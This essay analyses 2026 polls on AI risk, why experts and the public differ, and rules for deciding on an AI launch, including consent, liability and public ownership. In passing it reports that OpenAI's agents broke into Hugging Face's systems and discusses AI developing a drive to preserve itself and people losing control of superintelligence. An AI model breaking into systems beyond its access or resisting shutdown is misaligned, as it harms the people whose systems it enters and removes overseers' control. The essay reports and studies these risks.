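Two polls in autumn 2026 asked about AI as a threat to human survival. In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. In the October poll, 33% said there was a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

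If the two polls describe the same population, at least 15% of Americans (73 + 42 − 100) are concerned about human survival and still call AI good for society. They may think the danger is small, or they may think the benefits are worth the risk. A question about what probability of catastrophe people would accept would help distinguish these explanations, but no large survey in 2026 seems to have included one. The median of 1% in *Quick polls on AGI doom* came from only a handful of people.

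In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

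CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September poll in which most people who wanted AI to slow down didn't want it to stop. Respondents were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mixture of hope and worry, although its panel consists of volunteers, so Roser's warning applies to it. Wanting AI later rather than never is reasonable for a self-interested person. In the timing models, most people under 60 do better with a safer launch in ten years than with an immediate launch or no superintelligence at all.

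### Men and women, rich and poor

Women are more wary of AI than men. In Pew's 2024 survey, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to be good for the United States. The gap was larger among AI experts, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting this. More women than men work in the clerical jobs that AI can most easily do, so women may be right to expect less from it, but that can hardly explain the gap among AI experts.

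Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports NBC News's net ratings of AI by group, meaning the percentage of people with positive feelings about AI minus the percentage with negative ones. The rating was −20 overall, −41 among women under 50, and +2 among both men over 50 and people who called themselves upper-class. The pollsters also found that people with more education were less negative. Wealthier people own more of the companies that profit from AI, so their more positive views fit their financial interests. Yet in the ABC News poll, similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI will increase inequality, so people who expect to gain from AI don't necessarily expect everyone else to gain.

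Opinion varies even more between countries. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries about products and services that use AI. Stanford HAI reports that 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous. People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more excited than nervous. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous.

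This seems to support Bostrom's view that poor people should want advanced AI sooner, but Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world. Trust in government fits the pattern better. In the survey, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest share of any country. Trust may make people more hopeful about AI, or people who are hopeful about their country's future may also be more inclined to trust its government. International surveys also tend to reach richer, more urban people in poor countries, who may like AI more than other people there do.

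### What executives and staff say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, so he seems to have given up some of the money that gives insiders a reason to develop AI quickly. Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

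Senior figures in the industry have given similar odds. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His figure is not directly comparable with Hubinger's because it has no deadline and could include disasters that leave most people alive. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment methods, and says that most people could then die.

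Some people dismissed Hubinger's statement as marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a warning that its technology might end the world makes that technology sound powerful. But such a warning seems unlikely to reassure investors, especially alongside the admission that there is no plan. Sincere estimates can still be inaccurate, since people who have spent years arguing that AI is dangerous may overestimate the danger.

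Amodei has since called for a slower pace. Two months after a staff letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself only to the first. It could hardly do the other two alone, and accepting an evaluator puts a company at much less of a competitive disadvantage than slowing down would.

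Amodei's own estimate of 25% gives even a selfish person a reason to slow down. If we treat it as a risk of death and assume that safety work reduces it by 10% a year, the average person in Bostrom's basic timing model should wait nearly three years, until the risk has fallen to 19%.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that the industry needs to pace itself. But he has also argued that the public must accept some harm from AI because the benefits outweigh it. In GZERO Media's *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer largely accepts this argument, provided the companies that profit also pay for the damage.

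Altman's two positions are compatible, because AI can be worth building and still be safer if it arrives later. The weakness in his argument is that he adds up everyone's gains and losses. If AI gives an owner a gain of 100 and nine other people a loss of 5 each, the total is +55, even though nine of the ten people lose. Bremmer's condition would solve this for losses that money can replace. If the owner paid each of the others 5, nobody would be worse off and the owner would still keep 55.

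### What investors say

Anthropic's share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. Its prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to investors, mentions "existential risks to humanity" three times and national security 22 times, according to an opinion column in Mint. These counts don't show how likely the company thinks each danger is, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

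The columnist tells investors that they might lose money on the shares, but that not buying them won't help if humanity is going to die out. This is true for any small investor, and competitors in the race models reason the same way. If all investors think this way, AI companies can raise money no matter how dangerous their work is.

The column also points out that share prices show no sign of a coming apocalypse. Share prices would be a poor warning of extinction, because a trader who correctly bet on it would not be alive to collect the profit.

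In 2025 JUST Capital, a non-profit that studies whether companies treat people fairly, worked with the Harris Poll and the Robin Hood Foundation to survey investors and the American public. Semafor's *Investors vs. the public* (2025) reports that the two groups disagreed about how companies should distribute profits from AI, but that many investors wanted companies to share them with employees and customers. Martin Whittaker, who runs JUST Capital, said investors were giving companies "permission to focus on safety and social stability".

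He also argued that inequality and unrest are bad for investors when they begin to disrupt the system. An investor could therefore support sharing the gains purely out of self-interest. The survey measured what people said companies should do. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, and some of the investors might object if their own dividends fell.

Amodei expects distribution to become more important. In The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem*, he suggests that growth has been hard in recent decades and redistribution relatively easy, and that AI may reverse this. The column predicts that governments will have to tax capital more and income less.

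### What could explain the gap?

People can give the same answer to a pollster for very different reasons. Suppose someone sees advanced AI as the familiar gamble between a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100 in a catastrophe. Its expected value is +8, so she approves. Each of the following changes, made on its own, would lead her to refuse:

| Change | Cause | Expected value |
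|---|---|---|
| She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% | Probability | −4 |
| Success would bring her only 5 | Stake | −5.5 |
| The gains come so late that she counts them for a quarter | Horizon | −5.5 |
| She also counts a loss of 150 to her child in a catastrophe | Concern for others | −7 |
| She thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the gains will reach her | Trust | −5.5 |

If people are asked only whether the risks outweigh the benefits, their answers can't distinguish between the five causes. More detailed surveys give some evidence about each.

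*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how soon people should build AGI, defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Among those working in industry, 36% wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of the whole sample. Three quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon".

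These preferences were associated with beliefs about what AI is. Some experts saw future AI as a tool that people can always switch off, thought others exaggerated the risk, and tended to want AGI soon. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution. Industry staff averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57 when rating the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

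Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. In his sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think people overstate the risk, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The influence may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

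Field tested the explanation by giving participants a short text to read. The warnings about AI had no clear effect on their opinions, but with only 87 people left at that stage, divided among four texts, he could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sample was also weak because only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, 18 of the participants worked in industry, and most of the ten safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he had joined. The study dates from January 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

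Different estimates of the probability of catastrophe may therefore explain much of the disagreement between engineers and safety researchers, but they don't explain why the heads of AI companies go ahead, since Amodei and Musk don't think catastrophe is practically impossible. The public expects more harm from AI than experts do, even though it generally expects AI to be less capable. Stanford HAI cites a series of forecasts in which the two groups rarely agreed about future capabilities, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

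In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public. This is close to what the incentive models predict. Only 56% of experts expected AI to be good for the country, so at least 20% expected to benefit personally without expecting the country to benefit. But the survey measured what people expect to gain, which depends on their beliefs about AI as well as their real stake in it. The answers of an enthusiast with no shares in AI companies, or a sceptic with many, could therefore misrepresent their stake.

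A little of the gap between the experts and the public arises because most of the experts were men (about three quarters, judging by their overall figures). If half the experts had been women, the share who expected AI to be good for the United States would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

Pew asked the public and AI experts about the next twenty years, a period that covers both the near term and the start of the long term. A worker who expects ten bad years followed by ten good ones could answer either way. None of these surveys measured discount rates. Field asked respondents whether AGI is too far away to worry about, and found no detectable relation between their answers and how soon they wanted AGI.

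Bremmer thinks Americans are sceptical of AI because they don't trust the companies and leaders in charge of it, and the comparison between countries supports this view. But trust in companies can't explain the gap between experts and the public, because 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Experts differed more among themselves, with 60% of those at universities lacking confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Industry staff may know more about what their employers do to prevent harm, or they may be biased in their employers' favour.

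**Concern for others.** Present data cannot isolate this cause. In the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them, so at least 8% thought it was bad for society but not for themselves. They may have been judging AI by its effect on other people, but people can recognise that others will suffer without giving those losses much weight. Field asked experts about concern for AIs, and 57% agreed that some AI systems may have welfare that matters. Their answers had no detectable relation to how soon they wanted AGI. Neither survey measured how much weight respondents gave to other people's welfare.

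A better survey could give everyone the same hypothetical choice, with fixed odds and benefits, and ask for the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept. Researchers could then change who receives the benefits, who would die, or when the benefits arrive. If executives still accepted more risk than the public when only strangers benefited, different stakes and beliefs about AI could not fully explain the difference.

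### Does the age pattern fit the prediction?

A self-interested young person can wait longer for safer AI than an old person can, and so should usually want superintelligence to arrive later. Public opinion seems to fit this pattern. In the NBC News poll, AI's net rating among voters aged 18 to 34 was −44, the lowest of any group that Smith lists. In the October poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

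The NBC News figure comes from about 250 people, so it could be off by roughly ten points either way. The difference between young voters and men over 50 is still too large to be chance, but it is much less certain that people in their twenties are more negative than people in their thirties.

However, the prediction is about timing, and most of these questions weren't about when superintelligence should arrive. A 30-year-old who wants it in twenty years should still think it is good on balance. Many respondents were probably thinking of chatbots and the job market rather than a cure for ageing. The prediction also can't explain why women under 50 are so negative. Women's longer lives give them slightly more reason to wait, but this hardly matters at age 30.

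Politics explains at most part of the pattern. Net ratings were −36 among Democrats, −22 among independents and 0 among Republicans. If young voters were 50% Democrats, 30% Republicans and 20% independents, party alone would predict a net rating of about −22 for them. Even if they were all Democrats, it would predict −36.

NBC News's pollsters blame jobs. The relative fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations makes this plausible, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reports growing anger about AI among the generation now entering work. But graduates hold most of the exposed jobs, and the NBC News poll found that more educated people were less negative about AI. This may be because graduates also gain more from it. Three quarters of white-collar workers had used AI in the previous two months, compared with half of blue-collar workers.

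Lack of experience with AI doesn't explain young people's dislike of it either. Only 30% of retired people had used it recently, yet older people are less negative. Some young people may dislike AI because they know it well. In the October poll, 67% of those under 50 saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without it, compared with 62% of all adults. Or today's young people may be a more sceptical generation, in which case they will still be sceptical at 60. Only polls repeated over many years could show whether this is true.

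The effects of jobs and remaining years of life on people's views of AI are especially hard to separate because retired people have no job to lose and fewer years left. A survey could separate them by comparing people of the same age. If remaining years matter most, a 30-year-old with a life-threatening illness should want advanced AI sooner than a healthy 30-year-old in the same job. If jobs matter most, a young electrician should be less worried than a young translator with the same life expectancy.

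## How could groups with opposed verdicts reach a common decision?

A 30-year-old with a life-threatening illness may have good reason to want advanced AI sooner than a healthy 30-year-old does, but it can't arrive on a different date for each of them. Society needs a rule for combining people's verdicts into one decision. Economists and philosophers have proposed several, and these rules can lead to different decisions about the same launch even when everyone accepts the same facts.

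### Five rules applied to one launch

In this example with invented numbers, a society of 100 people is deciding whether to launch an AI that has a 20% chance of killing them all. Gains and losses are in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Some of the people are seriously ill patients, who would lose fewer years than the others in a catastrophe.

| Group | People | Gain if the launch succeeds | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected change per person |
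|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10 | 15 | 40 | +4 |
| Workers | 60 | 5 | 40 | −4 |
| Patients | 30 | 10 | 10 | +6 |

The simplest rule is to add up everyone's expected value. The total is 40 − 240 + 180 = −20, so this rule rejects the launch. The rule ignores who gains and who loses, so one objection is that it could justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% might live for centuries.

Prioritarian weighting counts gains and losses more heavily for people who are badly off. If a patient's QALY counts double and an owner's counts half, the total becomes 20 − 240 + 360 = +140, and the launch passes.

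A stricter rule requires that nobody lose in expectation. The launch breaks this rule because each worker has an expected loss of 4, and would do so even if only one worker stood to lose.

A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could pay the losers enough to make up for their losses and still be better off, even if they never actually pay. Governments rely on this test when they approve a project because its monetary benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a QALY is worth $500,000 to an owner, $100,000 to a worker and $50,000 to a patient, mainly because richer people can pay more. The owners gain $20 million and the patients $9 million, while the workers lose $24 million. The launch passes the test with a net gain of $5 million, although it lowers total well-being.

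In a majority vote, the launch loses by 60 to 40. The vote doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose, so the result is cheap to change. The owners could pay 11 workers slightly more than $400,000 each, about $4.4 million in total, and win by 51 to 49 without paying the other 49 workers anything.

Each rule has its own risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still allows the launch. The last column shows what happens if the patients never get the new treatments and so gain nothing from success.

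| Rule | Verdict at a 20% risk | Risk threshold | Risk threshold if patients go untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up expected value | Reject | 19.5% | 12.7% |
| Prioritarian weighting | Approve | 23.4% | 10.5% |
| Nobody loses | Reject | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kaldor-Hicks | Approve | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| Majority vote | Reject | 11.1% | 11.1% |

If the patients get treated, a launch at a 10% risk is acceptable under every rule. People who can't agree on a rule may therefore agree on when to launch, provided that waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk will fall to 10% after a few years. A patient who survives until then expects to gain 8 instead of 6, so even the patients should prefer to wait if fewer than a quarter of them would die in the meantime and the survivors' stakes stay the same. If more would die, the patients' interests conflict with the workers'.

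None of the rules deals easily with people who are not yet born. They can't vote, and nobody can compensate them if they are never born. A total can include them, but then they are likely to outweigh all 100 people in the example.

### Does priority for the worse off favour speed?

Bostrom argues that a prioritarian should want superintelligence earlier than someone who weights everyone equally, because the old, sick and poor have more reason to hurry. In the example, giving the patients extra weight raises the threshold from 19.5% to 23.4%.

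The argument depends on who counts as worse off. Giving extra weight to people with the fewest years left favours the old, and therefore speed, while giving it to people who have lived the fewest years favours the young, and therefore delay. Bostrom rejects counting years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because she has lived for less time.

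He finds it more plausible to count total lifespan. In rich countries, he suggests, people around 80 may have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people can look forward to decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. This measure also gives more weight to the old than to the young, so it favours speed. The result is less clear in poor countries, where many children die early.

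But a prioritarian could apply the weights to how people's lives turn out instead of to their current prospects. A 20-year-old who dies in a catastrophe has one of the shortest lives, so preventing her death should count for a great deal. Suppose the value of a life is the square root of its length, which gives more weight to years added to short lives. Suppose also that a launch carries a 20% risk of immediate death for a 20-year-old who would otherwise live to 80. If we simply count years, a successful launch must give her 15 extra years to justify the risk. If we use the square root, it must give her 21. For an 80-year-old who would otherwise live to 89, both methods require a little over two extra years. Priority for the worse off can therefore make a prioritarian more cautious about a launch that might kill the young.

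Bostrom's argument also assumes that the worse off will share in the gains. If the patients in the example go untreated, the prioritarian threshold falls from 23.4%, the highest in the table, to 10.5%, lower than under any rule except the one that lets nobody lose. It falls this far because the extra weight now applies to people who face the danger without benefiting. At a 20% risk, a prioritarian should approve the launch only if each patient has at least a 71% chance of being treated. Anyone who uses Bostrom's argument to support an earlier launch therefore needs a reason to expect that the poor and sick will benefit.

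### Consent

Any of the five rules could impose the launch on someone who objects. The rule that nobody may lose comes closest to protecting them, but it depends on whether they would benefit, not whether they agree.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that is starting to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman had no reliable estimate of the odds, might have been risking eight billion lives rather than four, and had asked almost none of the people at risk.

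The comparison makes the benefits look trivial, although Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes. An ambulance would be a fairer analogy for advanced AI. If one passenger will probably die unless she reaches hospital quickly, she may want the driver to jump, while the healthy passengers may not. Asking the passengers is still better than not asking, but it won't make them agree.

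Häggström accepts that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't work here. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, but nobody can opt out of a launch without vetoing it for everyone. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In August 2025, he thought neither condition had been met.

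One of these conditions is now closer to being met in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the midterm elections. But a vote based on anger about electricity bills doesn't show what the voter thinks about superintelligence, and about 96% of the world's people had no vote in these elections.

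Agreeing to take a risk once doesn't mean agreeing to take it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, the chance that humanity would have died out by the end is 51%.

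A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would let the US government exercise a form of consent on the public's behalf. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before companies could deploy such systems. Some violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison. The bill, introduced in September, had little chance of passing the Republican Congress.

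### Is deploying AGI an act of aggression?

Some critics go further and call deploying AGI without agreement an act of aggression, even if the AGI works as intended. They argue that the developer imposes a risk of death on everyone else, and that a successful AGI would spread its owner's values and give the owner power that nobody could resist. An owner with a workforce of obedient AGIs would not depend on people who can argue, resign or mutiny, as ordinary armies and companies do. Other countries would have reason to feel threatened, and might attack data centres or even start a war to prevent the launch.

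Defenders of technology reply that the same reasoning would condemn the Industrial Revolution, which also changed the lives of people who had no say in it and gave some countries power over others. They add that people in a free society may build and sell things without asking everyone first. If several companies offer AGI, customers can also choose one that serves their own values.

The strength of the argument depends on how AGI arrives. If many companies and countries develop it gradually, the comparison with industry is reasonable, and "aggression" is too strong a word for selling a product. If one company gains a decisive lead within months, other people have no time to adapt or find an alternative. The risk of extinction doesn't depend on this distinction. We let people drive even though they endanger pedestrians because the danger is small, most people benefit from cars, and drivers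 must obey laws and carry insurance. None of these conditions clearly applies to a launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone.

### Deaths from delay

People who die while AGI is delayed haven't agreed to the delay either. The rule that nobody may lose assumes that no launch will happen unless everyone accepts it. If the launch instead goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it, the patients can veto a pause, just as the workers could veto a launch. Consent therefore can't settle whether to launch or pause until people agree on what happens by default.

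One possible reason to make waiting the default is that causing harm seems worse than allowing it. Most of us think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. A failed launch would kill people who might have lived for decades, whereas a pause would allow deaths from diseases it didn't cause.

A government that bans AGI does more than fail to rescue people, however. It resembles someone who holds back a rescuer, which seems nearly as bad as drowning the victim. On the other hand, the police may rightly stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if its patient then dies, because holding back a rescue is easier to justify when the rescue endangers other people. The same applies to an AGI launch that could kill everyone. Launching and delaying therefore still differ morally, but by less than killing and doing nothing do.

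How much the difference between causing and allowing deaths matters depends on how far waiting reduces the risk. If a ten-year wait cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, it saves about 820 million lives in expectation, while around 660 million people die during the wait. Waiting is then better even if causing a death is no worse than allowing one. If the wait only cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, it saves about 82 million lives in expectation, while the same 660 million people die. Waiting is then better only if causing a death is more than eight times as bad as allowing one. Both calculations understate the case for waiting, because they assume that AI would have saved everyone who dies during the wait, and they leave out future generations.

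Short delays are much easier to defend. About 31 million people die in six months, so even if AI could have saved them all, a six-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points.

### The windfall clause

Groups are more likely to agree if the losers receive some of the gains. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do, so a worker who loses has no reason to accept the result unless the winners actually pay.

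A windfall clause is an AI company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed it in 2020. They measured windfall profits against the output of the world economy, since no company could earn a large share of that without a transformative technology. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because a company that thinks it has a 1% chance of earning such profits gives up only 1% of the payment in expectation.

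The same feature makes the clause useless against losses that happen before the windfall. If it applied only to profits above 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year, no company would owe anything today.

No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. A related idea is to agree in advance on policies that take effect after a specific event, such as mass unemployment. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute told Mother Jones that a network of researchers called the Windfall Trust is working on such commitments, which people may accept more readily before a crisis begins.

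### Public stakes and dividends

A public stake would give people part ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make each large AI company hand over half of its shares to a public fund. According to its summary, the bill would cover companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI and give them 90 days to transfer the shares. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI work from the rest. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm the public.

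Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly dividend of 5% could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 each for 342 million people.

It is less clear where the $350 billion would come from. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so it would depend on the dividends that companies pay, and Sanders has acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend per share. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. The payment to each person is

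payment = (public share × profits × fraction of profits paid out) ÷ population

If a half stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion. If their annual profits are 2% of that value, or $280 billion, and they pay out half, the fund receives $70 billion for its half stake, and each American gets about $205 a year.

OpenAI has reportedly made a much smaller offer. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, citing the Financial Times, describes early talks about giving the government a stake worth $42.6 billion. Altman wants other leading AI companies to contribute 5% as well. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at 1% to 5% and reports that the company had discussed the idea with White House officials for over a year.

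The next table compares these schemes, assuming that a fund pays out 5% of its value each year unless otherwise noted. The windfall clause in the last row takes 20% of profits above 1% of world output.

| Scheme | Money available each year | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all large AI companies, Sanders's estimate | $350 billion | $1,023 to each American |
| Half of all large AI companies, paying out half of $280 billion in profits | $70 billion | $205 to each American |
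| 5% of all large AI companies | $35 billion | $102 to each American |
| 5% of OpenAI alone, at a value of $852 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 to each American |
| Windfall clause, one company with profits of $5 trillion | $760 billion | $93 to each person on Earth |

The windfall clause is the only item in this table that pays anything to people outside the United States. If Sanders's $350 billion were divided equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get $43.

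Public ownership has an advantage over a fixed payment because it pays most when AI companies earn most, which could be when AI has taken over the most work. But if the companies' shares collapsed, the dividends would fall, and people who had come to rely on them would lose that income. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but this loss of income still counts against Sanders' claim that the public can't lose even in a collapse, reported in the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026).

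The main objection is that ownership changes what the public wants. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* warns that taxpayers would depend on the success of companies that displace workers and use vast amounts of electricity. A government that needed the dividends might hesitate to regulate those companies. This may appeal to AI companies. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. Cavello thinks that relying on part-ownership means accepting defeat on other kinds of regulation, and would rather reserve a fifth of each data centre for public use.

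The danger differs between the two proposals. A 5% stake gives the government income but little control, so the government would have a reason to go easy on the companies and no power to stop a reckless launch. Under the other proposal, commissioners would have half of the votes, enough to block such a launch. It is unclear whether they would do so, since the bill tells them to protect workers, public safety, competition, the environment and the fund's finances all at once.

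Neither proposal has become law. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave Sanders's bill virtually no chance when he introduced it. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. OpenAI's offer doesn't seem to have led to an agreement, and it would probably need an act of Congress too. President Trump likes the general idea of a public stake, but his officials disagree about its form. The treasury secretary prefers investment accounts for children, while the commerce secretary prefers a national fund. Harder's (2026) *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* finds that Trump's practice of taking stakes in companies is gaining support even as Democrats gain the power to investigate it.

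### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Unlike a dividend, it directs money to the people who were hurt and gives the company a reason to be careful. It works best when a victim can identify who caused a measurable loss, as Hugging Face could after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It does little for a graduate who can't find a job, because no particular company has wronged her.

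It also works badly for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the damage would be $10 trillion and the expected harm $10 billion. The company can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected cost is $1 billion, a tenth of the harm. In the race models, too, the penalty needed to stop a launch could be far more than anyone can pay.

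Governments could make companies pay for some of the risk in advance by requiring them to buy insurance. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another remedy, punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A company would owe these damages while it could still pay them and its victims could still collect.

Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead?* lists clear rules on when AI companies must pay for harm among the Democrats' plans for the new Congress. Lau and colleagues report that a group of business leaders has also called for such rules. Trump opposes mandatory federal limits on AI and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats.

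### What money can and cannot repair

Payments can make up for many near-term losses, though lost status or a lost vocation is harder to replace. A young office worker loses perhaps $860 to $1,700 a year on average, so $1,023 would cover much or all of that. It would cover only about a ninth of the $9,000 lost by each person who misses out on an exposed job. Equal payments to everyone are a poor way to help a small group with large losses. If the $350 billion went only to people who had lost $9,000, it could fully compensate 39 million of them, more than twice the number of Americans aged 22 to 25. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on AI firms would also target support, directing it to displaced workers.

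People can be paid to accept a risk of death beforehand, as higher wages attract workers to dangerous jobs, but they can't be compensated once they are dead. If a life is valued at $10 million, $1,023 compensates someone for a risk of death of about one in 10,000. If a faster launch adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, each American would need about $100,000 to accept it.

Some risks may be too large for any payment to offset. In the example with 100 people, the test valued a worker's loss at $400,000, as though she would sell any number of years of life at the same rate. But when θ is 2, meaning that extra consumption quickly loses its value, no amount of money could persuade an average American to accept a risk of death much above 18%. The launch carries a 20% risk, so money alone could not compensate workers with these preferences. A large enough payment might still win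 them over, because they would also gain some years of life from a success. But the winners gain only $29 million in total, so if each worker needed more than about $483,000, the launch would fail the Kaldor-Hicks test that it seemed to pass.

### Can the winners be held to their promises?

A promise to share future profits has value only if someone can enforce it later. Governments and companies have already broken or rewritten such promises. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, and any profits above the cap were to go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares.

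Alaskans could still vote and sue, and officials in two states had to approve OpenAI's restructuring. Advanced AI could weaken these checks. Companies share wealth partly because they need workers and customers, and governments provide schools and hospitals partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, the people who controlled it would need hardly anyone else. Courts could do little to restrain a company more powerful than the state, and a state with that much power could ignore its own courts.

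Owning shares is safer than holding a promise of future profits, because the transfer happens before anyone knows who will win. But a share is still a legal claim, and its owner depends on the company to report its profits honestly and on a court to make it pay. Votes that can block a launch offer more protection, as do liability insurance and federal approval, because the public can use them while the company still needs chips, electricity and permits. People who expect to have little power after a launch should therefore insist on payment and control before it, when they can still refuse.
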